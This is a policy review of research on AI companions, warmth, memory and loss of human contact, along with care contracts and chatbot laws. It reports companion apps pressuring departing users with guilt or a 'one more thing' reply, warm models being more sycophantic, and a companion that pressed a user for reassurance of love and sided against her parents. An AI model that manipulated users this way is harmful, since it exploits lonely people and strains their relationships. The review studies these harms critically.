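| Choice | Evidence | What researchers measured |
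|---|---|---|
| Making the AI less warm | Tested | Attachment, loneliness and social ties |
| Limiting its memory | Tested | The same |
| Letting users leave without pressure | Tested | Time spent chatting after saying goodbye |
| Prompts to contact other people | Partly tested | Loneliness and belonging |
| Devices that connect relatives | Partly tested | Mood and closeness |
| Time limits | Partly tested | Loneliness and contact after a complete break |
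| Break reminders, age limits, ending pay for engagement | Untested | – |
| Contract terms for care services | Untested | – |

A choice counts as tested here if a randomised experiment isolated its effect, and as partly tested if researchers tried it only in combination with other features, in a small sample or in an extreme form.

### Making an AI warmer or colder

Relationship-seeking AI shows personality, simulated feeling and personal interest to build a bond with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of more or less of this behavior. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

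Telling a model in words to be warm gives only rough control, and users can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had AI models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one personal and friendly and the other formal. They then trained a single list of numbers, v, to make the friendly reply more likely when they added v to the activations at one layer, and the formal reply more likely when they subtracted it. In the trial they added different amounts:

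new activations = original activations + λv

Here λ is the dose. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at 1 it was strongly relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more.

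Participants grew more attached over the same period. Each week, they rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster, although much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had talked to a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI company in future, but they felt less understood by the AI as the month went on.

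Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, below the highest dose, so a company that tones down a gushing chatbot could make its users more attached. The researchers scored the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so to reduce attachment, most companies would have to make their models colder than they are now, not just avoid excess warmth. In separate tests, the warmest models were also much more sycophantic than the coldest, so people may have become attached partly because the AI agreed with them.

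Psychosocial health did not improve. After a month, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, and social health differed by only 0.04 SD (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). The social health score combined loneliness with questions about how many relatives and friends people hear from and can rely on, so it partly measures lost contact. On this evidence, a warm AI reduces people's social ties almost no more than a cold one does within a month. Making AI colder may therefore reduce attachment without increasing the time people spend with friends.

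Attachment could still be harmful, since someone who comes to prefer AI company could drift away from friends over a year. Both versions might also have reduced contact equally, which the trial can't rule out because it had no randomly assigned group without daily AI conversations.

People with no one else to talk to would probably lose the most from a colder AI. Warm versions improved people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, though this benefit faded over the month. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

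### What limiting memory did

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much an AI remembers between emotional conversations, because they expect memory to speed up attachment. The Kirk trial gives this proposal little support. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them and saw it as slightly more like a friend (3 points). But memory had no significant effect on how engaging they found the AI or on their psychosocial health, and its other effects were mostly small or absent.

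One possible reason is that warmth already makes people feel that the AI knows them. Even without memory, people found warm versions more personalised than cold ones. However, the trial lasted only a month, and a chatbot that has stored several years of someone's confidences may be harder to give up.

A cap would also make AI less useful to people who depend on it. A widower with nobody else to talk to might have to explain every evening that his wife has died.

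### Letting people leave

Some companion apps pressure users who say goodbye to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI pose as a user, chat briefly with six popular apps and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, used no such pressure in any of its replies.

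They then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves, and many were just being polite.

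The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds. If it worked on someone once a day, they would lose less than ten minutes a week, so the direct effect on time with other people is probably small. Pressure may do more harm when it affects a user's other relationships. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman's AI companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents opposed a trip to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her.

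Lonely users would lose almost nothing if companies removed manipulative farewells, because the chatbot would still be there when they came back. This makes the change one of the easiest to justify, even without evidence that it increases human contact. But companies may not make it voluntarily. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, needy and controlling farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not. Companies may therefore drop the tactics that put customers off and keep the most effective one.

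### Prompts to contact other people

A chatbot could respond to a user's worry about her job and then suggest that she also tell her sister. Shi and colleagues recommend periodic prompts of this kind. If they work, the AI complements human company.

The closest test is a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks users about their mood and encourages them to act on their feelings by, for example, journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app or go on a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app became less lonely than those without it and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Both effects were small and only just statistically significant, and the study tested many outcomes.

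In the French trial, by contrast, people who had personal conversations with AI became lonelier. The results may differ because Flourish prompts users to turn to other people, but the students also used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The Flourish trial can't separate the effect of these prompts from that of the app's other features, and the researchers did not count how often students met anyone. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

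A suggestion to ring a friend could hurt someone who has none. The chatbot could first ask who the user sees, and suggest a local lunch club to someone who sees nobody. It would need to store the answer, which is another argument against strictly limiting its memory.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design, an AI companion that serves as a temporary bridge to human relationships. The paper argues that people who end one AI relationship without help moving toward human ones may start another. Companies that charge a monthly subscription have a financial reason not to build such a companion, because they lose revenue when people stop using it.

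### Reminders, time limits and age limits

Break reminders are meant to make people notice how long they have been talking to an AI. No published trial seems to have tested whether they increase the time people spend with others. They target long sessions, but *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot may be a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts.

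A reminder after three hours, the interval California chose for children, would miss most of the use that researchers have studied. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, no participant averaged even half an hour a day. Such a reminder is only a small burden on lonely users, but it probably has little effect.

A daily time limit would affect more people. The closest test of such a limit is the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, though it required a complete break. The break relieved loneliness no more in heavy daily users than in light ones, so cutting someone's use from three hours to one might not help much. Participants in the Kirk trial also became attached through conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, which almost any limit would allow.

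Time limits would be hardest on people who talk to AI for hours because nobody visits them. A housebound woman who reached her limit would still have no visitors. Letting users set their own limits would avoid this, but the people most attached to a chatbot may be the least likely to set one.

Age limits might protect teenagers' chances to practice friendship, but there is no direct evidence that keeping them off companion apps gives them more time with friends. They might switch to a general assistant or a video game instead. A limit could also take support away from a 15-year-old who is afraid to talk to his parents, and it would not help an 82-year-old widow whose daughter has shortened her visits.

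### Pay tied to engagement

Shi and colleagues want regulation to separate emotional support from engagement metrics, so that companies have less incentive to keep people talking. A company could reward managers for how useful people find the product rather than how long they use it, or charge a fee that doesn't rise with use.

Changing how a company earns money may not be enough to stop its app from pressuring users to stay. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising and pressured departing users most often. But Chai, which also carried advertising, pressured them less often than Replika, which carried none. The audit's six apps are too few to separate the effect of how they earn money from the effects of their other differences.

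Companies can also end up favouring warm chatbots without trying to increase engagement. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. Asking the same people again after twenty conversations would give warmth less of an advantage. This change is promising because it wouldn't restrict anyone's use, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained this way leaves people with more human contact.

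If companies could no longer earn money from engagement, they could also raise prices. Someone who lives on a small pension may be able to use an AI companion only because advertisers pay for it.

### Contract terms for care services

A council has more direct control over human contact than an AI company does, because it decides how many care visits to fund. No trial has compared contracts that protect those visits with contracts that don't. The case for protecting them comes from evidence on paid care. For example, when Medicare cuts reduced visits, other care did not replace them.

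The most important contract term is that nobody loses visits because of AI. The contract should fix the number and length of visits, using records from the three months before AI was introduced. A promise only to continue someone's home care is too weak, because the council could still cancel individual visits. The council could still reduce visits if someone recovers or asks for fewer, but whoever approves the reduction should not also be responsible for finding savings.

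Another contract term could require the provider to give clients the time that AI saves. Suppose AI note-taking saves 30 care workers 20 minutes each, or 10 hours a day. The contract might require staff to spend at least 8 of those hours with clients, and require the provider to report minutes of care per person. Without such a term, the provider can cut shifts, as some Japanese nursing homes may now be able to do under looser staffing rules.

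This conflicts with the aim of many councils, which buy technology to save money. A council whose budget is shrinking may have to cut visits with or without AI, and a contract can't create money for staff. The contract could still specify how much of the saving goes back into care, so that residents and councillors know what they are giving up.

A right to a human would let anyone who receives automated check-in calls have a person call instead, without losing other services. The contract should say how quickly that person will call, because the right is little use if nobody is available. Many older people won't use it because they don't want to be a nuisance or, if they have dementia, may not remember that they can. Staff should regularly ask every client whether they prefer an automated call or a person.

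Councils can also choose devices that connect people with their families. *Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot that guides two people with a close relationship through shared memories. In a study of 48 people, this chatbot improved mood and social bonding more than a simpler one that only offered memory prompts, though both helped. These results don't show that the chatbot is better than an ordinary phone call between the same people.

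A council that wants more family contact should pay the supplier per client, not per hour of use, and ask it to report how many calls to relatives were completed. The council should also tell relatives what the device can't do, so they don't rely on it the way Mark Clyde relied on his father's falls detector. Clients without relatives will need a different arrangement, such as a regular volunteer visitor.

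### What the law covers

Most laws on AI companions deal with disclosure, suicide and children:

| Law or proposal | Status | Does it address lost contact? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Signed in October 2025 | No; covers disclosure, crises and minors |
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | No; covers disclosure and crises |
| New York's S9051B | In force from January 2027 | Indirectly, for minors |
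| GUARD Act, US Congress | Bill introduced in October 2025 | No; covers disclosure and minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Yes, as a forbidden design goal |

SB 243 requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must also have procedures for referring users to crisis helplines and must report those referrals to the state. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

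An earlier draft of the bill addressed the causes of heavy use more directly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. It would also have required regular notices for all users, not only minors. The final law dropped the restrictions on engagement. In September 2026, California added a requirement that developers assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

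New York's first AI companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025 according to AlgeriaTech, requires operators to disclose that a companion is not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A newer state law, S9051B, will ban twelve categories of chatbot features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists several, including emotional appeals, flattery and any suggestion that the AI has a relationship with the user. Levy reports that the law also bans messages that encourage secrecy. This ban could protect children's conversations with their parents.

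Several of these features resemble those Kirk and colleagues varied, so New York will in effect apply to teenagers a change that researchers have tested on adults. The Kirk trial suggests that the change may reduce attachment, but gives little reason to expect more time with friends. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that some categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from what New York restricts. A cautious company might also remove expressions of sympathy, such as a chatbot saying "that sounds hard" to a child whose dog has died.

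Levy notes that Congress has done little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human. It would not require companies to find out whether adult users see fewer people.

China's draft addressed the loss of human contact most directly. It forbade providers to make replacing social interaction a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred services from simulating an older user's relatives. But a company can reduce human contact without intending to, so regulators would need to measure what happens to users as well as read the company's plans.

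### General assistants and the freedom to use them

Laws written for companion apps may miss most people who turn to AI for support. In the Kirk trial's opening survey, a third of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for most of this use, and only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship.

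Shi and colleagues argue that the law should clearly cover general assistants, and that checking each conversation separately is not enough because past use can gradually change whom people turn to. They want companies to tell new users that AI may reduce their preference for human support, and to notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support.

These notices are untested, and the second could be awkward. A man who complains about his boss while drafting an email might find a notice about emotional support useful, or he might be embarrassed and stop talking about the problem to anyone. The notices also would not affect the small favours that people no longer ask of each other, and a law probably could not bring those back without making AI's answers worse.

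New York's law may already cover general assistants. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) argues that its definition is broad enough, and that users will get the child's version of an assistant until they prove they are adults. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that companies must offer at least one way to verify age without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. Even so, an adult who doesn't want to prove her age could lose features that legislators meant to restrict only for children.

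The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would effectively keep minors from educational and research tools. The council represents New York employers, and its members have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions. Its concern is still reasonable if companies find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to build a separate version for them.

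Adults can also object that the company they keep is their own business. The Kirk trial gives this objection some support. Over the month, 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. A rule that makes every chatbot colder might help the second group but hurt the first. Companies could instead make a less warm style the default and let adults change it, although the people who switch might be those most at risk of becoming dependent.

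Restrictions can be especially painful for people who already have an AI companion. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Some young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described conflict after safety restrictions disrupted their AI relationships. Users quoted in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) felt "pushed away" by changes to a chatbot. A company could reduce this harm by applying new limits to new users first and giving existing users plenty of warning.

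Shi and colleagues propose that major AI platforms pay for independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human interaction, and publish the results. This avoids most of the earlier objections because an audit would not take a companion away from anyone or make its replies less warm. However, to show whether AI caused a decline in human interaction, the auditors would need randomised comparisons that also covered people who use AI only for tasks.
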